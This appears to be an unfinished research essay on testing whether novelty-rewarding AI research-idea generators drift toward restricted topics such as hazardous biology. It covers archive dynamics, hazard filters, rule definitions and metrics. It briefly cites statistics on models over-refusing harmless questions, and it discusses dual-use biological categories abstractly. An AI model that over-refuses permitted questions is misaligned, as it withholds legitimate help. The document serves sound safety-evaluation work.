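# Measuring drift toward restricted topics in novelty-driven research idea generation

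## Background: idea archives, novelty scores and restricted topics

The AI Scientist is a program that uses a large language model to do machine-learning research, from generating ideas to running experiments and writing the paper. The company Sakana AI built it with researchers at several universities, and Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) described the first version in *The AI Scientist*. A run begins with a small experiment that a person supplies. The language model proposes a variation on it, and the program stores the proposal and lists everything stored so far in the prompt for the next one. A newer version prompts the model for a proposal that "differs from what you have previously proposed" (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*).

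The store is called an archive, and each round of proposing, scoring and admitting ideas is called a generation. Someone who runs such a system for hundreds of generations may want to know whether it moves toward topics that its operators have ruled out, such as work that would help someone make a weapon. Drift is a rise over generations in the share, closeness or severity of restricted ideas, beyond any rise in a comparison run. The comparison run uses the same system from the same starting point, but removes the novelty reward or replaces it with another reward. If the comparison run shows the same rise, something other than the novelty reward caused it, perhaps the language model's tendencies or the starting material.

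### Novelty search and its score

The practice of rewarding difference comes from evolutionary computation, in which programs improve a population of candidate solutions by copying the better ones with random changes. Ordinarily, a fitness function scores candidates by how close they come to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that this measure can lead a search into dead ends. For example, if a simulated robot in a maze is scored by its closeness to the exit, a robot that stops in a cul-de-sac beside the exit scores well, and the search can get stuck there because the real route first leads away from the exit. Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a robot for behaving in a way that earlier robots did not, regardless of its distance from the exit. Novelty search did significantly better than the objective-based search in the maze and in a task where a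 two-legged robot learns to walk.

One generation of novelty search goes as follows:

1. Propose: the program makes new candidates by altering existing ones.
2. Compare: it measures how far each new candidate lies from the current population and from the archive.
3. Score: it averages the distances to the candidate's nearest neighbours.
4. Admit: if the score exceeds a fixed minimum, the candidate enters the archive permanently.
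5. Repeat: the highest-scoring candidates become the parents of the next generation.

The novelty score of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest neighbours of x. Lehman and Stanley leave k to trial and error, and the distance measure has to suit the domain. For a small example with invented numbers, suppose that the archive holds five ideas, that k is 3, that the minimum for admission is 0.45, and that only archive members count as neighbours.

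| Candidate | Distances to archive members, nearest first | Novelty score | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.3 | No |
| Q | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes |
| R, a rewording of Q that arrives after Q | 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.4 | No |

If R had come first, it would have scored 0.6 and entered the archive. Once Q is in the archive, ideas near Q score lower. Scores also depend on k. With k set to 1, R would score only 0.1. A small k lowers the scores of near copies more, while a large k measures how crowded the whole neighbourhood is. The calculation does not use subject matter, so an idea about crop yields and an idea about a weapon get the same score if they are equally far from their neighbours.

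The novelty score also does not push a search steadily outward. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* hypothesizes that candidates move into unexplored areas and then back into explored ones, because the density of earlier candidates is never quite even. If that holds for research ideas, a system could enter a restricted region, leave it and return, and comparing the first generation with the last might miss this.

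Novelty search admits useless candidates as long as they are different. The related quality-diversity methods also test for quality. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) counts both families among the approaches suited to tasks that need many solutions that perform well and behave differently. In MAP-Elites, a well-known quality-diversity method, the programmer divides the space of behaviours into cells. A new candidate enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it is better than the current occupant, which it then replaces. Once an idea occupies a cell in a restricted topic, the search will keep replacing it with better versions, so severity could rise while the number of restricted ideas stays flat.

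### Novelty in language-model systems

Texts, unlike positions in a maze, have no ready-made distance between them, but an embedding supplies one. A trained model turns each text into a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that are close together. A program can then compute the distance between two ideas much as it would between two points on a map. Idea-generation systems already use this kind of similarity to find literature. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, a survey by Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), describes many systems that fetch papers close in meaning to a query and add them to the prompt. Closeness in embedding space reflects subject and wording, but it does not measure how dangerous an idea is.

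The AI Scientist compares ideas in words. Lu and colleagues describe the language model as a "mutation operator", meaning that it replaces the random changes used in ordinary evolutionary computation. Each idea consists of a description, an experiment plan, and the model's own scores for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The prompt includes the earlier ideas and an instruction to justify how the new one differs. After up to three rounds of revision, the model checks the idea against the literature using Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. Each query returns the top ten results with their abstracts. The model has up to ten rounds to decide whether any paper overlaps significantly with the idea, and is instructed to be "a harsh critic for novelty". The program discards ideas that fail. Later prompts can also include the automated review scores of completed projects,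 so the archive also contains some information about quality.

Yamada and colleagues published the ideas from one run of this loop, which generated 50 ideas from a seed about grokking, the sudden late jump in a neural network's accuracy on examples it has not seen. From the second generated idea onward, the model gave every idea 8 or 9 out of 10 for novelty. Yet ideas 15 and 46 have the same short name, as do ideas 20 and 47, and ideas 19 and 32 both propose to raise the learning rate briefly at chosen moments in training. The literature check rejected ideas 20 and 47 and passed the other four. All 50 ideas concern grokking, as expected, because the starting code is a grokking experiment. A single run on a harmless subject cannot settle whether such systems drift. It does show that a verbal instruction to be different is much less strict than a distance threshold, and that a system can follow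 such an instruction for 50 rounds while staying close to its starting topic.

The literature check also introduces errors. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) audits seven existing checks alongside a new one, CLAIMNOV, which assesses a proposal claim by claim. In one test of 100 partly novel proposals, each with a borrowed contribution spliced in, CLAIMNOV kept 91 and the strongest existing check kept 76. An archive therefore excludes every proposal the check rejected, including those it rejected wrongly. If the check's error rate differs between fields, the mix of topics in the archive will shift for reasons unrelated to the novelty reward.

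### Archive search and the single pass

A system with a novelty check is not necessarily an archive search. According to *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, most AI scientist pipelines have some such check, and it determines which ideas go on to receive computing time and human attention. A system might ask a language model for 100 ideas, drop those that resemble published papers and return the rest. Its next run would check ideas against practically the same literature, and none of those ideas would descend from an earlier one. Such a system may well produce restricted ideas, even many, but it has no generations over which their share could rise.

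Many systems called AI scientists seem closer to this pattern than to novelty search. Shahhosseini and colleagues sort language-model ideation methods into five families: retrieval of outside knowledge, prompting, inference-time search, collaboration among several agents, and further training. None of these requires an archive that outlasts the task. A system that uses inference-time search, for example, may spend hours refining a single idea and then keep no record of it.

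An archive search can be distinguished from a single pass with a filter by emptying the store between rounds. If the next round's ideas change no more than the language model's usual randomness would explain, the system is a single pass with a filter. The AI Scientist should count as a modest archive search on this test, since its prompt carries earlier ideas forward. Lu and colleagues say only that the process can "in principle" repeat in an open-ended fashion, with finished work feeding later ideas, and the run that Yamada and colleagues print stops at 50. Figures for restricted output from single-pass tools are still useful as a baseline for archive systems.

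### What makes a topic restricted

A topic is restricted when a written rule forbids the system from pursuing it. The text of an idea may not show whether it is restricted. The same proposal to study how a pathogen spreads might be permitted in a public-health institute and forbidden in a service open to anonymous users. If the operators tighten the rule halfway through a run, the number of restricted ideas jumps even though the system's behavior hasn't changed. Measuring drift therefore requires choosing one version of the rule beforehand and applying it to every generation.

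Yamada and colleagues warn that their system could inadvertently create dangerous substances if someone asked it for novel biological materials and connected it to an automated laboratory. This risk shows why a rule is needed. In *Position*, a paper on the safety of AI that generates novelty without end, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) recommend principles that a system must never violate, but concede that these cannot capture every unsafe behaviour.

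Operators often have thousands of ideas, too many to review manually, so they use a hazard classifier, a program that gives each text a label or score for whether it falls under the rule. The classifier may be a small model trained on labelled examples, or a large language model given the rule along with the idea. Both kinds miss some restricted ideas and flag some permitted ones, so the flagged rate (the share of ideas the classifier flags) is only an estimate of the prevalence (the share that are actually restricted).

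### Why one check per idea is not enough

Even if a classifier checks every idea on entry and never makes a mistake, each generation could land slightly nearer the restricted region than the one before. Every idea would still be correctly labelled "permitted", so only a record of distances over time would show the movement. Two permitted ideas can also combine into a restricted descendant that no check of the parents would have flagged.

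Sheth and colleagues formalize this problem using a definition of open-endedness from Hughes and colleagues (2024), under which a system is open-ended if its outputs, or artifacts, are both novel and learnable to an observer. Artifacts are novel if, for an observer whose knowledge is fixed at time t, every future artifact is followed by a later one that is harder to predict. They are learnable if an observer who has seen more of the history predicts later artifacts better than one who has seen less. Television static is not learnable, because watching more of it doesn't make it easier to predict.

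Now let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A does, and let Mₜ stand for the observer's state of knowledge at time t. The estimated risk of an artifact that arrives at a later time s is the harm that the observer expects from it:

Rₜ(Aₛ) = E[h(Aₛ) | Mₜ]

The artifact is acceptably safe if this risk is no greater than a threshold ε. A failure of temporal safety certification occurs when there are times t < s < u such that

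Rₜ(Aₛ) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aᵤ) > ε

In words, artifacts that an observer judges safe at one stage do not represent the risks of later, more novel ones.

The formula is a little narrower than the paper's argument. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time t. Read literally, this means the observer could already expect trouble from the later artifact, and the mistake is to treat the earlier approval as covering it. The paper's argument concerns a harder case, where nobody at time t can foresee what the later artifact will be. Handling that case requires re-estimating the risk as artifacts arrive, with an observer who has seen the intervening ones.

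The definition also leaves open how often such failures happen. Novelty alone does not imply a failure, because a system's ideas could become more novel while remaining harmless. *Position* supports its case with reasoning and incidents involving deployed agents, but does not measure the contents of an idea archive. Its notation can still be used for that measurement. Let h equal 1 when an idea breaks the written rule and 0 when it does not. The risk of an idea is the probability that it is restricted, and the average risk over a generation is the expected prevalence.

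## Why a novelty reward might lead to restricted topics, and why it might not

The hypothesis is that a novelty reward causes drift toward restricted topics. Sheth and colleagues make a similar argument. A fixed reward gives an observer some basis for predicting how a system that learns from it will behave, but they argue that novelty pressure removes this basis and encourages divergence. Their example is a system that makes scientific discoveries, some benign and others that could enable dangerous biological agents.

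Their argument shows that such a system is hard to predict, but not that it drifts toward restricted topics. A search that moved unpredictably across all topics would reach restricted ones about as often as expected by chance. The restricted share would keep rising only if restricted topics differed from permitted ones in a way that affected the novelty score, even though the score ignores subject matter. They might differ in how many ideas the archive already holds on them, how much researchers have published on them, or how easily combining permitted ideas produces them.

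### Mechanisms that could cause drift

**Filters leave gaps in the archive.** *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) explains that the archive in novelty search tracks explored areas and pushes the search toward less visited ones. If a hazard filter rejects restricted ideas before they reach the archive, the restricted region stays empty while the rest fills up. An idea in that region then stays far from its nearest neighbours in the archive, however often the system has proposed something similar. A language model's refusals have the same effect, since the archive cannot store an idea that the model declined to write.

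Permitted ideas just outside the restricted region may also score as more novel, because they have neighbours on only one side. If they enter the archive and become parents, their descendants start from the edge of the region. A filter could therefore keep out every restricted idea and still draw the archive toward the boundary, at least until the area near the boundary fills up too.

**Hazardous work is often unpublished.** A literature check counts an idea as new if it finds no similar paper, whatever the reason for the gap. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) mentions that biodefence researchers must balance secrecy against informing communities about safety, and that some discoveries, such as more effective weapons, perhaps should not be open. This supports the premise that some hazardous work is missing from the literature, but the paper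 does not examine how a literature check would score such work.

Secrecy is also only one reason an idea might be missing from the literature. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* that a nonsensical text is trivially novel because nothing like it appears in the reference collection. Restricted ideas may be a small share of what a literature check accepts as novel.

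The literature also changes little during a run, so this advantage exists from the first generation. It raises the share of restricted ideas over time only if it compounds. Suppose 1% of ideas are restricted, restricted ideas survive the check 1.2 times as often as permitted ones, and offspring keep their parents' topic. The odds that an idea is restricted then grow by a factor of 1.2 per generation, and after ten generations the share is about 6%. In a single-pass system, which has no offspring, the share would be slightly too high from the start and would not rise.

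**Recombination can join two permitted topics.** *EvoGens* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that evolves a population of up to 40 research ideas, starting from a target paper and ten of its references. In each generation, a language model first rewrites every idea using a new literature search. The best-scoring ideas get closely related papers, the middle group gets papers from adjacent topics, and the lowest-scoring fifth gets papers from distant or unconventional directions. The program then clusters the old and rewritten ideas into 30 groups by embedding and takes the highest-scoring idea in each group as a parent. It pairs each unpaired parent in turn with the unpaired parent farthest from it in embedding space. The language model then writes new ideas that combine the two in each pair.

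Two parent ideas might each be permitted while their combination falls under the rule, for example if one concerns a laboratory technique and the other a class of organisms. Pairing the most distant ideas favours combinations that people in either field are unlikely to have considered, and the operators may not have considered some of them when they wrote the rule. EvoGens' scoring model would not necessarily give such combinations a low score, because it rates ideas on innovativeness, feasibility, significance, clarity, effectiveness and generalizability, but not on safety.

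Li and colleagues removed parts of the program to see what each contributed. In the table, novelty is the share of ideas whose similarity to every reference paper is below 0.4, and diversity is the share whose similarity to every other generated idea is below 0.8.

| Version of EvoGens | Novelty | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Random pairs instead of the most distant ones | 0.40 | 0.52 |
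| No recombination | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| The same kind of rewriting for every idea | 0.06 | 0.51 |

Recombination helped move ideas away from their source papers, but pairing the most distant parents produced no more novelty than pairing parents at random. If recombination produces restricted ideas, random pairing might produce about as many. Novelty also stayed roughly flat over the three generations, at 0.42, 0.38 and 0.40. All the ideas concerned natural language processing, and Li and colleagues did not measure hazard, so it remains an inference that moving away from the source papers brings ideas closer to restricted topics.

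### A toy model of the empty region

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of an empty region. It does not estimate the effect in any real system.

Two of the 100 topic cells are restricted. For each proposal, the system chooses a cell with probability proportional to 1/(1+n), where n is the number of ideas stored in that cell. Every cell starts empty, with a weight of 1, so the restricted cells initially receive 2% of proposals. A filter rejects every restricted proposal, and the system keeps no record of rejected proposals.

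Now let the permitted cells fill up until each holds 9 ideas. Each has a weight of 1/10, which makes 9.8 for all 98. The two restricted cells are still empty and have a combined weight of 2. Their share of proposals is

2 / (2 + 9.8) = 2/11.8 ≈ 17%

More generally, when each permitted cell holds m ideas, the restricted share is

2 / (2 + 98/(1+m)) = (1+m) / (50+m)

This reaches one half at m = 48 and keeps rising toward 100%. When m reaches 9, the archive holds 882 ideas, all of them permitted, and the filter has rejected about 100 proposals. Someone who inspected only the archive would never see a restricted idea.

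The model predicts that almost all proposals will be restricted in the long run, so it must leave something out. The next table shows the restricted share after changing one assumption at a time, at the same stage, when each permitted cell holds 9 ideas.

| Assumption changed | Restricted share of proposals |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| The system chooses all cells equally often | 2% |
| Rejected ideas count as visits to their cell | 2% |
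| The pull of empty cells is weaker: 1/√(1+n) | 6% |
| The filter misses one restricted idea in ten | 6% |
| 100 more permitted cells come within reach, all empty | 1.8% |

The result depends most on how the system treats rejected ideas. If it counts them as visits, the novelty reward for restricted cells falls at the same rate as for other cells, and the restricted cells' expected share stays at 2%. The rise therefore comes from combining a novelty reward with a filter whose rejections don't count toward the novelty score. A filter that misses a few restricted ideas weakens the effect, since those ideas partly fill the restricted cells. This is a poor remedy because the archive then contains restricted ideas.

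*Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* offers a precedent for keeping rejected candidates. Its two methods for generating game levels keep feasible and infeasible candidates in separate populations. Under certain conditions, they produced larger and more diverse sets of playable maps than existing algorithms did. An operator worried about hazards would want to copy only the record-keeping, since letting restricted ideas keep producing offspring would defeat the purpose. The operator would only need to store each rejected idea's embedding and include it when calculating novelty scores.

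The model also assumes that the system can detect empty cells. A program that computes distances to its archive detects them through the score, but a language model given a list of earlier ideas and told to be different has no record of which cells are empty. Its pull toward them might be closer to the weaker one in the table, or absent.

The model also assumes a fixed number of cells, so permitted topics lose their appeal only because the system cannot find new ones. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, compare archive search in finite and unbounded spaces. In a finite space of binary strings, the last few acceptable points became increasingly hard to find. In spaces with more dimensions, it was easier to generate candidates far from everything in the archive, and the archive's points filled much less of the available volume, about 43% in two dimensions but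 only about 0.5% in six. Research ideas are probably more like the higher-dimensional spaces, since one finding often raises several new questions. If so, many permitted topics remain unexplored, and a novelty reward gives the system no particular reason to prefer restricted ones. A system confined to one narrow field might still run out of permitted topics.

### Reasons to expect no drift

Safety training teaches language models to refuse harmful requests, and it probably also lowers the rate at which they propose restricted ideas unprompted. In the toy model, cutting the weight of the restricted cells to a tenth lowers their share from 17% to 2% at the stage when permitted cells hold 9 ideas. But with the lower weight, the share starts at only 0.2%, so it still rises about tenfold. A low rate of restricted proposals therefore suggests that the risk is low at that moment, but it does not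 rule out drift. Safety training prevents the rise only if the model never proposes a restricted idea, and even then the archive could move closer to the boundary.

Language models may also stay close to their training data. Davydov and colleagues compared text from SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, with their full training data. Both drew on that data over much longer passages than earlier work had reported. But when SmolLM continued a long document instead of writing from an empty prompt, its text was about as far from the training data as human writing was, and idea generators do work from long prompts. Further training to follow instructions also made the output more novel. Research ideas may be less novel than general prose. In Li and colleagues' tests, only 2% to 10% of the ideas from four other generators met the novelty threshold.

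An agent can also use increasingly unusual methods while still working on its assigned problem. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) studies agents on machine-learning engineering tasks and finds that those based on GPT-5 diverged further from human approaches over successive iterations. The paper interprets this as task-specific exploration rather than undirected divergence. The result is less reassuring if the assigned problem is already close to a restricted topic.

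A quality judge might also keep a search away from restricted topics. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) describes methods that add a novelty score to an ordinary objective, so that the search favours regions that are both little visited and promising. If the judge marks hazardous ideas down, the regions containing them will look less promising. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on the weights. EvoGens gives significance a weight of 0.20 and innovativeness 0.25, so if its judge took 5 points off a hazardous idea's significance, 4 extra points for innovativeness would cancel the 1.0 lost from the total. A judge with no safety criterion might even mark such an idea up, because hazardous results can be significant and feasible. A quality judge therefore limits drift only if it marks hazardous ideas down by enough, which operators can test by giving it hazardous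 ideas to score.

The most general objection is that a novelty reward may spread ideas evenly across the space, in which case restricted topics would come up only in proportion to the share of the space they occupy. According to *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), the preference for sparse regions pushes novelty search toward exploring the space uniformly. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* also cites work showing that novelty search tends toward uniform sampling of the behaviour space. Bowman and Grindrod report the stronger claim that it eventually behaves like uniform random search, although they think a method with an archive should do better.

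That objection seems right about the long run, but the restricted share can still rise along the way. A run that begins among harmless topics has a restricted share near zero. If restricted topics make up 2% of the reachable space, spreading out evenly will raise the share to 2%, where it will level off. This counts as drift if the comparison run stays near its starting topics, but it is much less alarming than a share that keeps climbing. Telling the two apart requires a run long enough to reach the plateau, and some searches may never get that far. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) notes that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and a search lost among millions of permitted topics may not come near a restricted one.

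A novelty search can also drift in one direction by chance. When Bowman and Grindrod chose parents mainly from the newest members of the archive, the search added points more efficiently but left gaps behind, and the whole archive shifted in a kind of group random walk. EvoGens is similar in that it fills each new population only with ideas from the current generation. Nothing in this process favours restricted topics, so one run might move toward them and the next away. A single run that drifts toward a restricted region is therefore weak evidence for any of the mechanisms above.

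### What each side predicts in a comparison run

These explanations predict different results when a tester runs the same system with and without the novelty reward.

| Explanation | With the novelty reward | In the comparison run |
|---|---|---|
| The filter leaves restricted topics empty | Restricted proposals rise as permitted topics fill up; the rise stops if rejected ideas count as visits | No comparable rise |
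| Hazardous work is unpublished | Restricted ideas pass the literature check more often from the start, and their share grows if they have offspring | No such advantage if the run also drops the literature check |
| Recombination joins permitted topics | Restricted ideas appear with permitted parents from different fields | Similar numbers if the run still recombines ideas |
| The search spreads out evenly | The restricted share rises to a plateau | The share stays near its starting level |
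| The archive wanders at random | Some runs approach restricted topics and others move away | Also varies between runs if the parents are mostly recent |
| Safety training, familiarity or the judge prevents drift | The restricted share stays low and flat | The same |

Recombination complicates this test. If both runs recombine ideas, both may produce more ideas on restricted topics over time. This would not count as drift, although the operators would still have a problem. A third run without recombination would show whether recombination caused the increase.

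Researchers have already run a pair of this kind on a different question. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents searched for ways to reduce sycophancy and power seeking in language models, once freely and once under a novelty filter. The filter allowed training on a proposal only if a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 5 with web search, rated its surprise above 60. A rejected proposal used up one iteration, and the agent could resubmit without limit. The benchmarks and the computing budget for each method stayed the same. The winning methods from the filtered search were much more novel than those from the free search. Their best score was higher on sycophancy and about equal on power seeking. The filter set a threshold for entering the search rather than a reward that grew with distance, and the comparison covered the novelty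 and performance of the winning methods, not the share of hazardous proposals. The result does show that a novelty requirement can change what automated researchers come up with while the rest of the system stays fixed, and the hypothesis depends on this.

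## Deciding what to count and where in the pipeline to count it

Testing these predictions requires counting the restricted ideas in each generation. The result depends on how the operators wrote the rule, which quantity the tester tracks, and where in the pipeline the tester measures it. Two testers who choose differently can disagree about whether the same run drifted. Testers should therefore make these choices before the run, when nobody knows which choices would favor the result they want.

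### Writing the restricted region down

The examples here come from biology, where governments and researchers have spent decades writing rules for hazardous research. An operator worried about chemistry or computer security would need a different rule but could write it in the same way.

The simplest rule is to restrict any idea that involves an agent on a list, such as the pathogens and toxins that the United States regulates as select agents. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) accept that such lists draw clear lines and help to control access to whole organisms. They argue against using lists to evaluate AI, because biotechnology increasingly takes parts of organisms to confer new traits, so a dangerous project need not involve a listed agent. This weakness matters more in a novelty-driven system, since the ideas that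 score well are often those the people who wrote the list did not foresee. A list can also restrict too much, for example by covering a better diagnostic test for a listed pathogen.

Another option is to define the region by what the research would bring about. The United States Government (2026) did this in July 2026, in the policy that replaced its 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. The new policy names seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment. It bars federal funding for research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. Research that could lead to such an outcome may receive funding only after an independent body has reviewed it.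 The regulations on select agents remain in force.

Outcome rules cover unlisted agents, but they take more judgment to apply. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects to how broadly the policy defines its categories. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules. Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem. Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) describes a screening standard due to shift on October 13 from checking what a sequence resembles to checking what it does. The promised guidance had not appeared eleven days before that date.

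The US policy has another gap for idea generators. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The policy does apply when a proposal based on such computations includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent. An operator who copied the definition unchanged would therefore count many hazardous design ideas as permitted.

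Pannu and colleagues' list covers computational work. It matches each outcome in the 2024 policy to AI capabilities that could help produce it, such as designing proteins that let a pathogen escape existing immunity. They call the examples illustrative rather than exhaustive, and say that evaluators still have to turn them into concrete tests. Because the list describes what an AI model can do, a tester using it on an archive would have to ask whether each idea proposes to build or use such a capability.

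A questionnaire can flag a wider range of research. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) presents 15 questions for people who work with microorganisms, each answered "yes", "no" or "unknown". Eleven concern the biological agent, one asks whether others could misuse the knowledge or technology, and three ask about harm to ecology, the economy and society. More "yes" answers make it more likely that the research has dual-use characteristics, but the number does not measure how severe the harm would be. Any "yes" or "unknown" leads to a conversation with a safety adviser, so a tester would have to add a cut-off. A one-paragraph idea would probably draw many "unknown" answers, because the questions are written for a researcher who knows the project.

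The table below applies the four kinds of rule to invented ideas. Each entry is one plausible reading, and reviewers could disagree about several of them.

| Invented idea | List of agents | 2026 outcome rule | Questionnaire | List of AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faster diagnostic test for a listed pathogen | Restricted | Permitted | At least two "yes" answers | Permitted |
| A way to make an unlisted pathogen harder to treat | Permitted | Restricted if the consequences could be serious | "Yes" on drug resistance | Restricted |
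| Software that predicts which changes make a pathogen harder to treat | Permitted | Permitted | Probably "yes" on misuse of knowledge | Restricted |
| A yeast that turns sugar into an illegal drug | Permitted | Unclear | "Yes" on harm to society | Permitted |

A rule can also grade hazards by severity. Pannu and colleagues sort their capabilities into two categories and propose that evaluators prioritize the one on pathogens with pandemic potential. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) uses three tiers in a benchmark of 542 questions that test whether language models refuse hazardous requests and answer harmless ones. The top tier has 249 questions on narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should refuse to answer for general users. The middle tier has 149 questions on dual-use methods that verified scientists should be able to ask about. Models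 should always answer the remaining 144, many of which are deliberately close to the boundary. Questions about select agents carry a separate tag, so the benchmark includes the select agent list without relying on it.

The questions are requests for information, so a tester would have to rewrite the tier descriptions to fit research proposals. Marshall and colleagues also call the tiers a snapshot that will need periodic review as new risks emerge. A fixed set of themes, like a list of agents, could miss a new kind of hazard.

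For an idea archive, the best starting point seems to be an outcome rule with two severity tiers, a sentence stating how it treats computational work, and a tag for listed agents. The rule should allow the label "unclear", since new ideas will include cases nobody foresaw. When reviewers settle an unclear case, they should apply the decision to every generation back to the first. They should label ideas without knowing which generation each came from, since expecting later ideas to be worse could bias their labels.

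The tester then saves a dated copy of the rule and uses it for the whole run, because official definitions can change. The United States Government must review its policy at least every four years, and agency guidance due in mid-November 2026 may change how people read the seven outcomes. If the operators need a stricter rule partway through, they can enforce it on the live system while the tester keeps counting under the old one. A stricter filter changes what enters the archive, so the comparison run needs the same change at the same generation.

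### Choosing the quantity

The share of ideas that are restricted is the easiest measure to understand, but it treats a minor breach and a potential catastrophe alike. A severity-weighted share gives more weight to ideas in the upper tier. Closeness to the boundary measures how far permitted ideas are from the restricted region, usually by their distance from reference texts in embedding space. A tester can also count the generations until the first restricted idea, or calculate the share of lineages (an idea and everything derived from it) that contain a restricted idea.

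These quantities can give conflicting results. The table below gives invented results for two runs of 20 generations. Each run starts from 20 ideas and produces 50 ideas per generation, or 500 in each half. Restricted ideas have a weight of 1 in the lower tier and 5 in the upper tier.

| Quantity | Novelty run, first half | Novelty run, second half | Comparison run, first half | Comparison run, second half |
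|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ideas, lower tier | 10 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Restricted ideas, upper tier | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted share | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Severity-weighted share | 2.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Median distance of permitted ideas from the restricted region | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lineages with a new restricted idea | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
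| Generation of the first restricted idea | 4 | – | 2 | – |

The novelty run improved slightly when measured by restricted share and a great deal when measured by lineages, and its first restricted idea came later than in the comparison run. But the weighted share more than doubled, and the permitted ideas moved closer to the boundary. Plausibly, most lineages left the restricted region while two went deeper into it. An operator would want to know about those two, and the plain share would not reveal them.

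The weights are a matter of judgment. In this example, the weighted share rises if the upper-tier weight is above 1.5 and falls if it is below. Testers should therefore fix the weights before the run and publish the counts for each tier, so that readers can apply their own weights.

The time to the first restricted idea depends heavily on how many ideas the system produces. Suppose each idea has a constant 0.5% chance of being restricted. With 50 ideas per generation, the chance of at least one restricted idea is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, and the average wait is about 4.5 generations. With 200 ideas per generation, the chance is 63% and the average wait is about 1.6 generations. There is no drift in either case because the rate stays constant, yet a long enough run will almost certainly produce a restricted idea. One mislabeled idea can also change this measure completely. The measure may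 be useful for deciding how soon human oversight has to begin, but it is weak evidence of drift.

The lineage measure shows whether a rise in restricted ideas comes from many lineages or from one prolific one. If the system combines ideas, a child belongs to both parents' lineages, and the tester has to decide whether to count it in each. Older lineages are also more likely to include a restricted idea because they have more members. Counting only lineages that gain a new restricted idea in a given period, as in the table, partly avoids this problem.

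A reasonable plan is to name the restricted share as the main measure and the weighted share and closeness as secondary ones, and to report all three regardless of the results. Otherwise, a tester who can choose among five quantities will often find one that rose by chance.

### Choosing the stage

A tester could count ideas at four stages. The language model writes raw proposals, refusals and the hazard filter remove some of them, some of the rest enter the archive, and the system or its operators select a few for experiments. Raw proposals are the best evidence of where the search is heading, while the archive determines what later generations build on. Ideas selected for experiments are closest to causing real harm, but there may be too few of them to reveal a trend.

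The toy model above had a perfect filter, which kept the archive clean while the restricted share of proposals rose from 2% to 17%. A less reliable filter also hides most of the change. Suppose the system makes 500 proposals per period and the filter stops 95% of restricted ones. At a restricted share of 2%, there are 10 restricted proposals, and the filter misses 0.5 on average. At 17%, there are 85, and it misses about four. Someone who inspected only the archive would find about four restricted ideas among more than 400 permitted ones and might attribute them to chance, even though the filter was receiving more than eight times as many restricted proposals as before. If the filter later failed or someone switched it off, the archive would fill with restricted ideas much faster than anyone would expect from its history.

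Testers should therefore measure drift mainly on raw proposals, including those the system rejects. This is harder when the language model itself refuses to write an idea, because there is no text to label. Testers should count refusals separately and should not assume that every refused idea was restricted. In Marshall and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of hazardous questions, 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of the questions that models should always answer. A model might also avoid a hazardous topic by proposing something else instead of refusing, and no count of outputs would detect this.

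Refusal rates can also change while a study is under way. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models within weeks, using the same questions and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous questions rose by 28 percentage points, GPT-5.5's fell by 15, Grok 4.20's fell by 12 and Claude Opus 4.8's stayed the same. The share of these questions that GPT-5.5 answered rose from 32.8% to 47.7%. If refusals worked the same way for research ideas, a generator built on GPT-5.5 would have begun to write about 45% more restricted ideas with no change in its archive or novelty score, and a tester could easily mistake this increase for drift.

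Ideas selected for experiments need a second check after the results come in. Vennis and colleagues advise researchers to repeat the Quickscan when a project changes, when it gives unexpected results and before publication, because the answers describe only the current situation. The United States Government requires funded researchers to evaluate their work continuously and to stop if it begins to meet the definition of dangerous research. An idea that the tester labelled as permitted in generation 5 might therefore need a different label after its experiment. The tester should store the new label beside the old one, since only the old one is comparable with the labels of ideas that were not selected for experiments.

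### Keeping the measure separate from the selection

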